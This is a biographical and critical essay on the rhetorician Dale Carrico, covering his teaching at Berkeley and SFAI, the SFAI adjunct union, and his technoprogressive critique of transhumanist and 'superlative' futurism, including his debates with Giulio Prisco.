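# Dale Carrico: Berkeley rhetorician, Amor Mundi blogger and critic of futurism

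## Career: Berkeley, the San Francisco Art Institute and the blog

Dale Carrico is an American rhetorician who earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, taught there and at the San Francisco Art Institute (SFAI), and wrote a blog called Amor Mundi. People who follow arguments about artificial intelligence mostly know Carrico through the blog, which spent years criticizing transhumanists and singularitarians. Transhumanists advocate using technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. Singularitarians believe that smarter-than-human AI will arrive and transform the world, and work to make that go well. Carrico knew these circles firsthand from a fellowship, held from 2004 to 2008, at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots.

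Carrico approached futurism as a reader of arguments, not as an engineer. Rhetoric at Berkeley is a humanities department whose doctoral programme, by the university's own description, combines rhetorical theory with contemporary critical theory and examines how people in law, politics, science and other fields build their arguments. Frederick Dolan, who taught there for most of two decades, remembers it as "something of a wildlife preserve" for scholars of literature, film, law, sociology and philosophy. A student there could write a dissertation about cryptography enthusiasts and treat their manifestos as literature.

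The blog's title, Amor Mundi, is Latin for "love of the world", a phrase associated with the German-born political thinker Hannah Arendt (1906–1975). Arendt saw politics as something people do together in public, by speaking and acting among others who differ from them. Carrico often criticizes technological prophecy for leaving this activity out.

### The dissertation

Biographies date Carrico's doctorate to 2005, which fits the blog, where Carrico posted the dissertation in sections that year. The introduction, *Pancryptics* (2005), went up on 5 December. Carrico uses the title word to evoke a universe made entirely of code, and the concealment and endless deciphering that go with it. The subject is privacy, and why arguments about new technology so often become arguments about privacy.

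Carrico opens with Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the physicist's problems closely resemble the cryptographer's, with the laws of the universe corresponding to the cipher system and the evidence to intercepted messages. Carrico objects that this turns science into a private encounter between one mind and a secretive universe. He argues that scientists settle what to believe in public, by investigating a shared world with shared methods and reaching a consensus that they may later revise. He then turns to Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science, who wrote in 1985 that biology and the communications sciences both translate the world into "a problem of coding". Haraway saw an ambition to control in this translation, while Carrico finds something closer to theology in Turing's analogy. Other people and their disagreements are missing from both the analogy and the translation Haraway describes.

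Much of the rest concerns people who hoped that technology would do the work of politics. "Markets From Math" covers the Cypherpunks, privacy activists who looked to encryption to bring about what some of them called crypto-anarchy. "Markets With Eyes" takes on the novelist David Brin's "transparent society" and its cameras, and the conclusion, "Markets Without Matter", covers virtual reality. Carrico finds in all three an argument that free-market technophiles keep making about one technology after another. They claim that the technology will soon arrive and upset existing institutions so thoroughly that regulation, and the tedious bargaining among people with different interests, will give way to a spontaneous market order.

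Such an argument can still be right about the technology (encryption did spread almost everywhere), and Carrico does not try to judge whether it is in the introduction. He objects to the inference that a technology will bring about the end of politics. After spending years on that inference, he was likely to notice it again in predictions of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at most intellectual work.

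Carrico already had his method, too. Arendt had remarked in 1958 that nobody paid science fiction the attention it deserved as a vehicle of mass feeling. Carrico thought this now applied to the science fiction in corporate forecasting, management books and policy papers, so he read the polemics and policy writing of Brin, Cory Doctorow, Bruce Sterling and Vernor Vinge instead of their novels. Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity.

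In a section posted that April, *PXIII. What We Talk About When We Talk About “New” Media* (2005), Carrico wrote that technology critics habitually lay out the wild hopes and then the wild fears before taking a sensible position between them. Carrico admitted to doing much the same. The approach of the media scholar Erkki Huhtamo, who proposed tracing the stock figures that reappear whenever a new machine unsettles people, seemed more promising to Carrico. Carrico's own examples include Icarus, Frankenstein, the robot slave and gray goo (a runaway swarm of nanomachines). Amor Mundi often reads like a bad-tempered catalog of such figures.

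### Teaching

Carrico was teaching at Berkeley the same year. His *Syllabus for Rhet 110, Summer, 2005* (Carrico, 2005) laid out a six-week course in advanced argumentation, subtitled "Varieties of Techno-Ethical Discourse". Students learned the mechanics of argument through texts about technology. They discussed two cypherpunk manifestos, by Timothy May and Eric Hughes, on the day they studied the Toulmin schema, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's way of splitting an argument into its claim, the evidence for it and the often unspoken rule that connects them. They watched *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which a computer arrives in the research department run by Katharine Hepburn's character. On the last day they read Arendt's prologue to *The Human Condition*.

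The first week included four habits of argumentative writing: stating a strong thesis, defining terms, supporting claims and anticipating objections. Carrico was still teaching them more than a decade later. In *Born Every Minute*, Carrico (2016) mentioned having given every student the same handout for twenty years, and defined a strong thesis as one you can imagine an intelligent person opposing. It seems fair to hold Carrico's own polemics to this demanding standard.

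The syllabus for "Critical Theory A: Critique, Subjection, Prostheses", which Carrico (2005) posted in the autumn, does not name a school, but the course was very probably at SFAI. Carrico wrote in 2014 of having taught there for over a decade, and in *Thinking What We Are Doing* (2017) described Critical Theory A as probably the course taught most often over those years. The 2017 post's title echoes a line in Arendt's prologue. The post comes from a statement of teaching philosophy and is the clearest short account of Carrico's thinking.

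Carrico sees critical theory as a return to the old rhetorical tradition, concerned mainly with telling literal from figurative language and judging how much effect the figurative kind has. Carrico reads Nietzsche, Marx and Freud as teachers of one skill, recognizing a fetish. A fetish is roughly something people have made, or a figure of speech, that they then mistake for a plain fact. For example, Carrico wrote in the dissertation that what lies ahead of us is open, yet we speak of "the future" as if it were the destination of a road we were on. Carrico credited the art students at SFAI, more than anyone at Berkeley, with shaping this view.

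A fair amount of Carrico's teaching had nothing to do with technology. In *Descriptions and Syllabi for My Courses at Berkeley This Summer*, Carrico (2012) listed Rhetoric 103A, "Are We Not Men? Classical Rhetoric for Real", which ran from Sappho and Homer to the late Roman orator Libanius. Students were to read speeches about heroes and men as reflections on a world in which many people were neither. The other course that summer, Rhetoric 20, covered interpretation and returned to fetishism, with a screening of John Carpenter's *They Live*. Carrico (2015) taught 103A again under the title "Patriarchal Convention and Conviction in Classical Antiquity".

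Carrico returned to teaching about technology in summer 2017 with Rhetoric 166. The syllabus, which he posted that June, covers law and digital democracy. In it he asks students to consider what "AI" does as a figure of speech in legal and cultural argument, leaving aside whether AI is possible. He also asks whether the term helps to excuse algorithms that nobody is accountable for. Students were to watch *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a defence computer that takes over, and read Vinge on the singularity the following day.

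### Amor Mundi

The blog was running by 14 May 2004, the date of *New Technology Loosens Controls Over Images of War* (2004). The post responds to a *New York Times* article suggesting that digital photography might end up holding everyone more accountable. Carrico liked the hope but distrusted the reasoning, because people had once expected television, cinema and encryption to democratise the world as well. In Carrico's view, technology is never neutral, since it always disturbs somebody's position, but people have to make it serve the many instead of the few because nothing in the nature of a tool ensures that.

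The slogan above the posts, "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All", more or less summarizes that post. In *And Now, a Few Words About Democracy* (2006), Carrico describes democracy as the idea that "people should have a say in the public decisions that affect them", which many different institutions can put into practice. The second half of the slogan therefore places a condition on the first, that technology will benefit everyone only if everyone has a say in it.

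On the early blog, Carrico posted syllabi, the dissertation and definitions of terms alongside commentary, including a glossary in October 2004 titled *The Emerging Techno-Ethical Terrain*. It contrasts "bio-conservatism", opposition in the name of the natural to modifying human beings, with "tech-progressivism", an early form of the position Carrico later developed at the IEET.

By January 2016 the blog had changed. Carrico was pasting in whole threads of numbered tweets from Twitter, and many of the threads were about the contest between Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. He also posted light verse, including four lines on a billionaire's rocket, and occasionally a long essay like his earlier ones. In one essay he recommended a post by Richard Jones, who wrote *Against Transhumanism* and had noticed transhumanist language creeping into the World Economic Forum at Davos. Carrico added that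 innovation and progress are thoroughly social and political, and that no discovery determines who will benefit from it. His tone was harsher than in 2004, but his argument had hardly changed. He kept posting until at least 29 June 2017.

### The union and the end of the school

SFAI called most of its teachers visitors. According to Adjunct Action's *SF Art Institute Adjuncts Vote by a Landslide to Form a Union* (2014), about 200 people, or 78% of the faculty, worked part-time without job security from semester to semester. The school paid them by the course, and many earned less than $30,000 a year without benefits, while students paid almost $40,000 in tuition. One teacher joked about having been visiting for 17 years. Adjunct Action was the union's own campaign and had a strong incentive to make conditions look bad, though the trade publication Higher Ed Dive also reports about 200 adjuncts.

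In spring 2014 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sought an election, and the school's president, Charles Desmarais, emailed the part-time faculty about it, according to KQED's *Yea or Nay*. Carrico replied on Amor Mundi in a post that survives in Daily Kos' *San Francisco Art Institute Union Buster*. The post begins with the school's best-known possession, a 1931 Diego Rivera fresco of artists and labourers building a city together. Carrico points out that Rivera had founded a union of technical workers, painters and sculptors, while the administration displayed his fresco and fought the SEIU. Desmarais had described himself as the proud son of a Teamster shop steward and, in the same letter, called the SEIU "a huge outside force". Carrico asked why a better organised staff should be incompatible with the community that the president kept invoking.

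According to the post, labour had never been the focus of Carrico's politics, which centred on gender, the environment and what Carrico called democratic technoscience. Even so, this was Carrico's third union drive. The first was in the 1990s at a university library in Georgia, where Carrico worked while studying for a graduate degree in philosophy. The second was at Berkeley, where the United Auto Workers organised the graduate instructors and Carrico served for a while as steward for the Rhetoric Department.

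At the end of May the adjuncts voted 124 to 35 for the union. In Adjunct Action's announcement, Carrico spoke for the winning side about security, standing and ending "a climate of fear", but did not mention pay. Higher Ed Dive noted that in the announcement as a whole, the lack of respect seemed almost to matter more than the money.

A contract took nearly three more years. In February 2015, adjuncts walked out of class on the first National Adjunct Walkout Day. SFBay (2015) reported that Carolyn Duffey, a part-timer at SFAI, had been a "visiting" teacher for 11 years and also taught at Stanford to make ends meet. Duffey later sat on the bargaining team. SEIU 1021, the local branch, announced that members had ratified their first contract, which was for three years, on 30 March. The announcement gave no year but called the day a Thursday, which points to 2017. That June, Carrico was assembling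 a dossier for assessment under the "new union contract".

It is unclear how much job security the adjuncts won. Under SEIU 1021's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* for 2021 to 2024, a successor to the first contract, new instructors still worked one semester at a time, and managers largely kept the right to decide whom to rehire.

By then the school was failing. In March 2020 its leaders announced that they would admit no new class that autumn, according to KQED's *San Francisco Art Institute Suspends Enrollment, Plans Layoffs* (2020). They also planned to lay off both tenured and adjunct teachers, The Art Newspaper reported. That October the University of California's regents took ownership of the campus to prevent a foreclosure, and SFAI became their tenant. Rivera's fresco, which appraisers had valued at $50 million, was now the school's "most liquid asset", its spokesperson said. The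 unionised adjuncts opposed a sale and told the board that the mural "is not a commodity", according to Hyperallergic's *Plan to Sell Diego Rivera Mural at San Francisco Art Institute*.

A merger with the University of San Francisco fell through in July 2022, and SFAI ended its degree programmes on 15 July, according to its statement in Inside Higher Ed. It filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which leads to liquidation, on 19 April 2023 (KQED, 2023). Its creditors included laid-off teachers still owed severance pay, according to Hyperallergic's *San Francisco Art Institute Files for Bankruptcy*. A non-profit belonging to Laurene Powell Jobs bought the campus and the mural in 2024, and The Art Newspaper reported in March 2025 that the site would again become an art school, studio-based and unaccredited.

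It is unclear whether Carrico was among the teachers SFAI laid off, or what Carrico has done since. The last firm evidence of Carrico's teaching is the Berkeley syllabus and the SFAI dossier, both from June 2017. Biographical notes that still describe Carrico as an adjunct at SFAI are out of date.

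## Technoprogressivism and the IEET years, 2004 to 2008

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. They expected a long political fight over human enhancement, which means using drugs, genes or implants to improve a healthy body or mind. Seventeen years later, in the IEET's *Letter from the Executive Director*, the institute's director recalled that Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, both members of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, had been denouncing enhancement as the end of humanity, and that groups on the left and right had been campaigning for bans. The founders wanted people to be free to use these techniques, and wanted public institutions to make them safe and widely available.

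The institute had close ties to transhumanism. Bostrom had helped create the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now called Humanity+. Hughes became the WTA's executive director in 2004 and resigned in November 2006, mainly to put more effort into the IEET, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). George Dvorsky, who also helped start the IEET and later chaired its board, wrote in Gizmodo that he had joined the transhumanist movement hoping to steer it away from a *Brave New World*.

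Biographies list Carrico's title at the institute as Human Rights Fellow. People were likely to assume an IEET fellow was a transhumanist, and within months they were asking Carrico about it.

### Doubts about the label

*The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, an essay by Carrico that the IEET published in two parts in December 2004, begins, "I'm not a transhumanist, but I play one on Google." Students and friends had been puzzled by what they found when they searched for Carrico's name, and Carrico could not work out what being a transhumanist would commit anyone to. If the word means approving of technological modification, it seems to cover people who wear glasses or have had vaccinations, but if it means looking forward to uploading one's mind into a computer, it leaves out many people who call themselves transhumanists.

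Carrico then contrasted joining the American Civil Liberties Union, which people do to get certain results, with joining a church, which they do partly to belong. He thought that belonging could get in the way of results. A group built on a shared identity has to keep deciding who is really a member, which takes time, and it puts off people who would have supported one of its campaigns without sharing its creed.

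Carrico also suspected that conservatives paid so much attention to a tiny movement because its oddest beliefs could discredit everyone who supported medical research. Carrico therefore asked both sides to take great care before calling people transhumanists if they would not use the word themselves.

All this was friendly. Carrico described Hughes as a close colleague and political ally, and did not ask transhumanists to give up their name. But Carrico already distrusted movements in the first year of the fellowship, before working out an alternative in any detail.

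The second part of the essay offered the beginnings of one. Carrico defined bioconservatism and tech-progressivism, the two terms from that October's glossary, to use in place of "transhumanist" and "luddite". Carrico called them sensibilities and expected most people to be drawn to both, since you can't infer much about someone's views on automation from their views on reproductive cloning.

### Beyond technophilia and technophobia

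Carrico gave a fuller statement in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, which he first posted in June 2005 and kept expanding until at least August 2006. He starts by noting that a technophile is naively enthusiastic about technology and a technophobe dreads it just as uncritically, but English has no equally familiar word for someone who focuses on technology and thinks critically about it. Carrico took this gap seriously because people who lack a word for a position tend to mistake it for one they can already name.

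Some people took Carrico for a technophile because he believed that technological development was the last force in the world that might still be revolutionary, and that it might finally end poverty and illiteracy. Others took him for a technophobe because he also believed that it would nearly always be dangerous when companies or national interests drove it without democratic control. The two beliefs are compatible, since each is about what technology does under particular political conditions.

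The later definition of technoprogressivism puts its conditions before its support for technology. Technoprogressives hold that technological development can and should be "democratizing, sustainable, and emancipatory", so long as democratic processes and accountable authorities regulate it and the people it affects share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. The 2004 version began with "active support for technological development in general", whereas the later one limits support to "such" development, meaning development that meets these conditions. I think this small edit matters because it makes safeguards a condition of supporting a new technology, where technoprogressives had previously started out in favour and then asked for safeguards.

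Carrico also insisted that technical and social progress are one project. It is odd to call an invention progress if it enriches a few people and poisons their neighbours. Carrico's less obvious claim was that fairness, education and democracy, though desirable in themselves, could no longer cope with the world's problems without new science and technology to support them. The essay's remark that the means to end poverty have existed since the eighteenth century does not support this claim, since it suggests that politics was the whole obstacle. The essay has better evidence in renewable energy, which a fair society would still have to invent, and in the digital networks that Carrico hoped would help citizens organise.

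In a February 2007 essay for the IEET, Carrico granted that both kinds of progress were indispensable and asked whether either should come first. The 2005 essay already leans toward putting politics first, with a section headed "The Politics Are Prior to the Toypile".

### The technorealists

The technorealists, an earlier group of writers that included Douglas Rushkoff, Paulina Borsook and Andrew Shapiro, had tried something similar. In their manifesto, they described changes in communications and computing as both good and bad, and they hoped to expand the "fertile middle ground" between techno-utopians and neo-Luddites. They called themselves technology critics, in the same sense as food critics. This is arguably the term Carrico thought was missing.

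Carrico liked these people and was sorry that technorealism had fizzled, but he argued on Amor Mundi in July 2005 that it was inadequate. A middle position depends on where the extremes are. If the enthusiasts promise more next year, the midpoint moves towards them, although nothing about the technology or its effects has changed. Carrico therefore placed technoprogressivism "BEYOND" technophilia and technophobia, not "BETWEEN" them. It has its own goal, progress, and its supporters may agree with either camp on a given question.

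The manifesto's list of principles also bothered Carrico because it gave equal standing to a broad claim about the world ("Technologies are not neutral") and a view about one policy ("Wiring the schools will not save them"). More generally, Carrico was wary of movements that publish principles in a founding document and expect members to sign, and called them an embarrassingly twentieth-century way of doing politics. Carrico preferred open conversations and campaigns for particular things.

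This is a little hard on the technorealists. They also wanted people to use technology in keeping with "basic human values", a goal that does not depend on where the extremes are. They left open who decides what those values require, and Carrico's answer was the people whom the technology affects.

Carrico sometimes took a middle position himself. A section of the expanded 2005 essay is headed "Regulation Between Relinquishment and Resignation". Relinquishment was the technologist Bill Joy's proposal to ban certain self-replicating technologies, and resignation was Carrico's name for leaving everything to the market. The section's argument is better than its heading, because it rejects both policies for a reason unrelated to moderation. Carrico contends that either one would hand development to the least scrupulous people available.

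### Campaigns and consent

Carrico had in mind campaigns for a basic income, universal healthcare and a democratic world federation. He warned that anyone hoping for robot armies and medical immortality would find the programme disappointing. The technoprogressive contribution was to connect these old demands to new technology. A basic income, for example, would let people refuse bad jobs and would also offset the way automation concentrates wealth. Carrico added that it would pay citizens to write, criticise and share work online, much as the early American republic had subsidised the post.

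Consent connects these demands to the debate about enhancement. Carrico borrowed the term "morphological freedom" from the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who defined it as "the right to modify oneself according to one's desires". Sandberg based this right on people's ownership of their own bodies. Carrico thought this was inadequate, because someone who agrees to a risky treatment out of poverty or ignorance has consented in name only. In his view, real consent requires reliable information, an income and healthcare, so the right to modify oneself requires something like a welfare state.

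Carrico also wanted the right to protect people who refuse modification, so that a deaf person who values being deaf could stay that way, whatever a doctor considers optimal. Carrico objected to calling any change an "enhancement" as if that were a neutral description, since people disagree about what would make them better off. That objection became one of Carrico's main complaints about transhumanists.

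Still, Carrico is far more hopeful about future technology in the essay than his later reputation would suggest. He looks forward to cheap nanoscale manufacturing, "rejuvenation medicine" and even a space elevator, provided that democratic reform comes first.

Carrico spoke about consent at the IEET's conference on human enhancement and human rights, held at Stanford Law School from 26 to 28 May 2006. The IEET's call for papers, *Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights* (2005), names Hughes as the chair, as do Hughes's announcement, *IEET Enhancement Conf* (2006), and Boing Boing (2006). Some biographies say instead that Carrico chaired the event. In the abstract, posted as *Alone With Our Thoughts* (2006), Carrico argues that it is hard to say what counts as consent to a treatment that would alter the mind, because consenting is itself something a mind does.

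The organisers argued that banning consensual enhancement would threaten human rights more than the technology did. They also invited people who disagreed, including William Hurlbut of the President's Council on Bioethics, who was on the programme with Bostrom. By then the new word was in use outside the institute. Reason's conference report, *Human Rights and Human Enhancement*, described the IEET and several co-sponsors as "technoprogressive groups".

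### Hughes and democratic transhumanism

Hughes wanted many of the same things as Carrico, but he wanted to pursue them as a transhumanist. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) set out a "democratic transhumanism" that would use public institutions to spread the benefits of enhancement. In 2005 he and Carrico were on the same panel at a basic income congress.

One reason for a left-wing transhumanism was the movement's existing politics, much of which, Hughes complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, came from elitist, male American libertarianism and had little to offer people worried about whether new technology would be safe or fairly shared. Hughes also thought transhumanism had better origins than its libertarians suggested. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet had hoped for much longer lives and freedom from drudgery, and the French Enlightenment had joined such hopes to equality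 and a strong democratic state. On this view, a left-wing transhumanist was recovering a tradition. Hughes favoured a "big tent" in which liberals, greens, anarchists and conservatives could all contribute.

Carrico quoted this case at length and answered it in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), whose title suggests how relations had changed. Hughes had presented support for a basic income as part of transhumanism and belief in the singularity as a subculture within it. Carrico thought the reverse was true, that hardly any transhumanists wanted a basic income and most believed in some version of the singularity. He gave no figures for either claim, though both came from years of arguing with transhumanists.

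Carrico objected to the big tent because, he argued, there is no such thing as technology in general for people of every party to support. A green and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about what to build, who should own it and who should bear the risks, and technology politics consists mostly of those disagreements. In his view, a movement that sets them aside for the sake of unity helps whoever already holds power.

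Hughes could reply that movements change, and he claimed that the anti-government right was losing influence among transhumanists. If so, a socialist could do some good inside the movement. Carrico had once hoped that friendly argument could do much the same, but he had given up on it.

### What happened to the word

The author's note to Carrico's *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), on the IEET's site, does not explain why the fellowship ended. In a November 2007 reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, Carrico still described the institute as "graciously" republishing posts from the blog.

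In a 2015 post on Amor Mundi, Carrico recalled having stopped using "technoprogressive" so as not to seem to endorse what transhumanists were doing with the word, and regretted having been "too nice early on to transhumanists, thinking them educable". The post does not explain the departure either.

The same post records an argument with Ramez Naam, a writer on enhancement who had also spoken at Stanford. Carrico called Naam a transhumanist. Naam disliked the term because he thought it cut its users off from the public, and he quoted an old passage in which Carrico seemed to agree. Carrico answered that an author's own label isn't decisive, because citations and associations count too. That may well be right, but it differs greatly from the 2004 advice.

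Transhumanists kept using the word "technoprogressive". In March 2009 the IEET published Mike Treder's *What is a Technoprogressive?*, which opens with a definition from Wikipedia. Much of that definition matches Carrico's from 2004 almost word for word, down to the "actual stakeholders" who share the costs, risks and benefits. In November 2014 several transhumanist organisations signed a Technoprogressive Declaration, which gave technoprogressivism a founding document with signatories, as technorealism had. Carrico had disliked this about technorealism. In a 2016 interview on the IEET site, however, Hughes called technoprogressivism an "ideological tendency" that would never have one defining text, which is close to what Carrico had wanted in 2005.

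The IEET still uses the term, and its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) defines a "technoprogressive" orientation as the belief that technological progress can be good for people so long as technologies are "safe and equitably distributed". Carrico's definition also used the words "so long as", followed by a demand for democratic control.

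## The critique of "superlative" futurology

Carrico turned these complaints about transhumanism into a theory while still an IEET fellow. Superlative futurology, or superlativity, is Carrico's name for futurism that turns practical questions about technology into hopes of superintelligence, near-immortality and limitless plenty. Carrico's most compact account of the idea is *A Superlative Schema*, a post on Amor Mundi dated 26 October 2007 that the IEET republished the next day.

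The post begins with the old theological puzzle of how God can be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good at once. If God can do anything at any moment, it is hard to see how God could also know everything in advance. It is also hard to see why a good God who knows about suffering and could stop it does not. Carrico thought that people who expect technology to make us godlike inherit these problems. Carrico wrote that they cope by reducing each impossible attribute to something that sounds like an engineering target, much as a child copes with an unimaginable God by picturing an old man with a long beard in a stone chair.

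| Attribute of God | Superlative version | Worldly matter behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

Warranted knowledge means beliefs that people can justify to one another by shared tests. Consensual healthcare is medicine that people choose freely, in the demanding sense of consent that Carrico developed at the IEET. Commonwealth is what a society holds in common.

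Carrico claims that superlative hopes get their passion from the religious term and their sense from the worldly one. The hope of living for a thousand years, for example, makes sense as a hope for treating diseases, which doctors already do. But few people build a movement around a better treatment for arthritis, so on Carrico's account the excitement must come from the old wish to escape death. The dream of living forever also leaves out politics. It needs only one person and a technique, whereas real healthcare involves patients who may refuse it and voters who argue over who pays. In *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008), Carrico described people as giving up concern for the world they share in exchange for a vividly imagined outcome that they call "the future".

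The rows don't fit equally well. Superintelligence is a plausible stand-in for omniscience, but a very long life is not much like unlimited power. Abundance isn't the same as goodness either, though a benevolent God is supposed to provide for people, and people who had everything they wanted might have less to fight about. The more serious question is whether the excitement has a religious source. Carrico's evidence is mostly the resemblance, but at least one prominent transhumanist, James Hughes, saw it too. In a letter that the IEET posted four days before the schema, as part of *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), Hughes wrote that transhumanism had much in common with spiritual hopes for "deathlessness, superhuman abilities, and superior insight".

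### The essay in *Existenz*

Carrico revised the scheme for an academic audience six years later. In March 2013, the Karl Jaspers Society of North America held a session on "post-humanity" in San Francisco (Walters 2013, *Transhumanism, Post-Humanism, and Human Technological Enhancement*). Existenz published the papers that autumn as *The Future of Humanity and the Question of Post-Humanity* (2013). The other contributors included Max More and Natasha Vita-More, leading transhumanists whom Carrico was criticizing.

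*Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) draws seven distinctions. The first two separate particular technologies from "technology" in general, and progress towards chosen ends from destiny. The next two separate superlative futurism from mainstream futurology and from a kind of futurism that defends nature, which Carrico calls "supernative". The last three separate posthumanism, as a critique of humanism, from transhumanism; futurist ideas from futurist subcultures; and "futurity", the openness of the present, from The Future as a single fixed thing.

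The essay also revises the schema, replacing superlongevity with "supercapacitation" as the counterpart of omnipotence. The new term covers enhancement and mind uploading as well as long life, which fixes the weakest row. Carrico also makes the worldly column more concrete. He replaces knowledge in general with network security and user-friendly software, which superlative futurists supposedly inflate into Friendly AI, the project of building a superintelligence that would be safe for people. This change is less successful, because a network could be perfectly secure while a machine on it pursued a bad goal of its own, which was what worried the people who wanted Friendly AI.

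### Mainstream, superlative and supernative

Mainstream futurology, in Carrico's sense, comes from World Bank reports, think-tank white papers and TED talks. It offers trends and scenarios, and Carrico distrusts both. He sees a trend as a story told after the fact and then treated as a force with its own momentum, often to sell something. He sees a scenario as science fiction without plot or characters, offered as a prediction.

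Superlative futurists take the same habits further. They promise an escape from death, where an advertiser promises younger-looking skin, and they may belong to organisations whose members promise it to one another. Carrico sees "absolute continuity" between the two, which is largely why such a small movement seemed worth so many blog posts. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), Carrico compared studying the movement to reading Ayn Rand to understand free-market policy. Officials who carry out that policy may never have read her novels, but Rand states without embarrassment what they half assume. Carrico also feared that powerful interests would adopt a diluted version of the transhumanists' ideas.

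That is a good reason to read transhumanists, but it doesn't show that a World Bank economist shares their wishes, since someone forecasting electricity demand may only want a decent estimate. Carrico grants that every proper discipline makes forecasts from its models. His complaint therefore applies only to forecasts based on a story rather than a model, and a critic would have to show which forecasts those are.

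"Supernative" futurists are roughly the people Carrico had earlier called bioconservatives. He counts them as futurists because, he argues, the natural order they want to preserve never existed, so they too are trying to impose an imaginary world on the future. Transhumanists would define what counts as an enhanced human being and bioconservatives what counts as a normal one, whatever informed adults may want for themselves. Carrico calls both positions eugenic.

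The two sides also both believe the promotional claims about future technology. Carrico's example is C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* about "Conditioners" with complete power to engineer human nature. Lewis was horrified by the prospect but had little doubt that it was coming.

In his essay in the same issue, More replies to the charge of eugenics. According to Walters, he holds that enhancement has no single goal and that people should choose their own limits. Carrico would say that the word "enhancement" still hides the question of what a person gives up. For example, cosmetic surgery can make a face more like a celebrity's but remove its distinctive features. But a patient may know this and still want the operation, and Carrico's own principle of consent would allow it. The charge of eugenics is fair against anyone who would set the standard for other people, which many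 transhumanists say they do not want to do.

Carrico's alternative to both camps comes from Arendt. Scientists should explain their work in ordinary language, so that the people it affects can judge it and bargain over it, and opposing a particular technology on its merits is part of that process. Carrico places this kind of politics "between the deranging extremities" of the two futurisms, whereas in 2005 he had insisted on the word "BEYOND".

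### Ideas and the people who hold them

Carrico thinks readers should ask not only whether a transhumanist's argument works, as they normally would with a philosophy paper, but also who is making it, because transhumanists are also "kinds of people". They adopt a name, join organisations and often pay dues, so a reader may need to know who funds them and which institutions they have passed through.

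The main example is Nick Bostrom, who helped start the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET, then became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Carrico observes that each institution was further removed from the transhumanist movement than the one before, but that the interests, including medical enhancement and the danger of superintelligent AI, stayed much the same. Carrico finds quite a lot of Bostrom's writing philosophically interesting, but asks whether it isn't also ideology, a signal of membership, and publicity for the organisations.

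It is reasonable to ask about affiliations. Max More, for instance, was running Alcor, a company that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, and so had a stake in what the public thought of the idea. But affiliations are a poor guide to what anyone believes. Carrico had belonged to the IEET too, and a reader who inferred Carrico's opinions from that would have got them badly wrong.

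Carrico also recognised that this approach changes how criticism feels to those being criticised. What a critic regards as close reading "may feel like hate speech to a member of a futurist subculture", a reaction Carrico had some experience of by then.

### Prisco's defence

Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist and former manager in European science and technology centres, had been arguing with Carrico on Amor Mundi for some time. In *Superlative Church* (20 October 2007), Carrico quotes Prisco's complaint that the blog's language was "unnecessarily conflictive and insulting". In the comments, Prisco compared Carrico's "RobotGodphobia" to homophobia. He said the suffering involved was not comparable, but argued that Carrico wanted to exclude people from politics because of a private preference that had nothing to do with politics.

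Carrico answered that the post described general tendencies, and that anyone who felt insulted had recognized themselves in the description. Carrico also argued that people who have staked their identity on one technological outcome will hear disagreement as persecution, and then can't deliberate openly about which outcome would be best.

In November the IEET published Prisco's "In Defense of Superlativity". Prisco assumed that nothing is supernatural and that science can in principle analyse everything. He concluded that our bodies and minds are very complicated machines that people could one day understand, reproduce and improve. He also assumed that he was the information encoded in his brain, because he could not see what else he might be. He therefore thought it should someday be possible to move a personality to something that lasts longer than a brain. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and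 forecaster of the singularity, expected this within a few decades, and others thought it would take thousands of years. Prisco guessed the end of this century or the next. He did not expect to live to see it, so he had signed up for cryonic suspension, the service Alcor offers, because he thought any chance was better than none. He concluded that the future might be beautiful or ugly, but "it will be what we make of it".

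In his reply, which the IEET also published, Carrico first complains that Prisco had ignored his actual charges. His five charges were that superlative talk is sensational and spoils public deliberation; inflames irrational fears and fantasies; encourages faith-based groups and identity politics; suits elites; and shows in extreme form what is already wrong with mainstream talk of progress. Prisco had argued that uploading was possible, which answers only part of the first charge.

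Carrico then disputes the argument itself. A machine is something that somebody devised, but organisms and many other natural things can be studied scientifically although nobody devised them. Calling the body a machine suggests that a better model must be available. Carrico also points out that information always needs a material carrier, so talk of a self "migrating" out of its body may not make sense. Even if there is no soul to leave a frozen brain, it doesn't follow that doctors will ever be able to revive that brain.

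The last point is clearly right, and Prisco's "works in principle" does not address it. The objection to "machine" is weaker than it looks, because people can copy things that nobody designed, as chemists do when they synthesise a natural compound. Prisco did consider the carrier, since he proposed changing it. Carrico raises the hard question of whether the result would still be Prisco, but does not settle it.

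The reply is also unfair in one place. Carrico quotes Prisco as writing "This [belief] makes me happy" and responds "Honesty, at last!", as though Prisco had admitted to believing in uploading for comfort. In the full sentence, which Carrico had reproduced earlier in the same post, Prisco wrote that he was happy for his grandchildren, because he didn't expect uploading in his own lifetime. Carrico also describes superlative believers as anticipating an "imminent arrival", though Prisco expected uploading to take about a century.

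### Other replies

Some transhumanists accepted the description. Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, called Carrico's three superlatives "a perfect summary of what we want and need" and thought them "seemingly inevitable" so long as civilisation kept progressing. Carrico replied that if Anissimov meant only that better medicine, software and manufacturing would be good, nearly everyone agreed and nobody needed a movement to say so. If he meant something more, Carrico argued, he was taking over the work of real researchers for a purpose that was not theirs.

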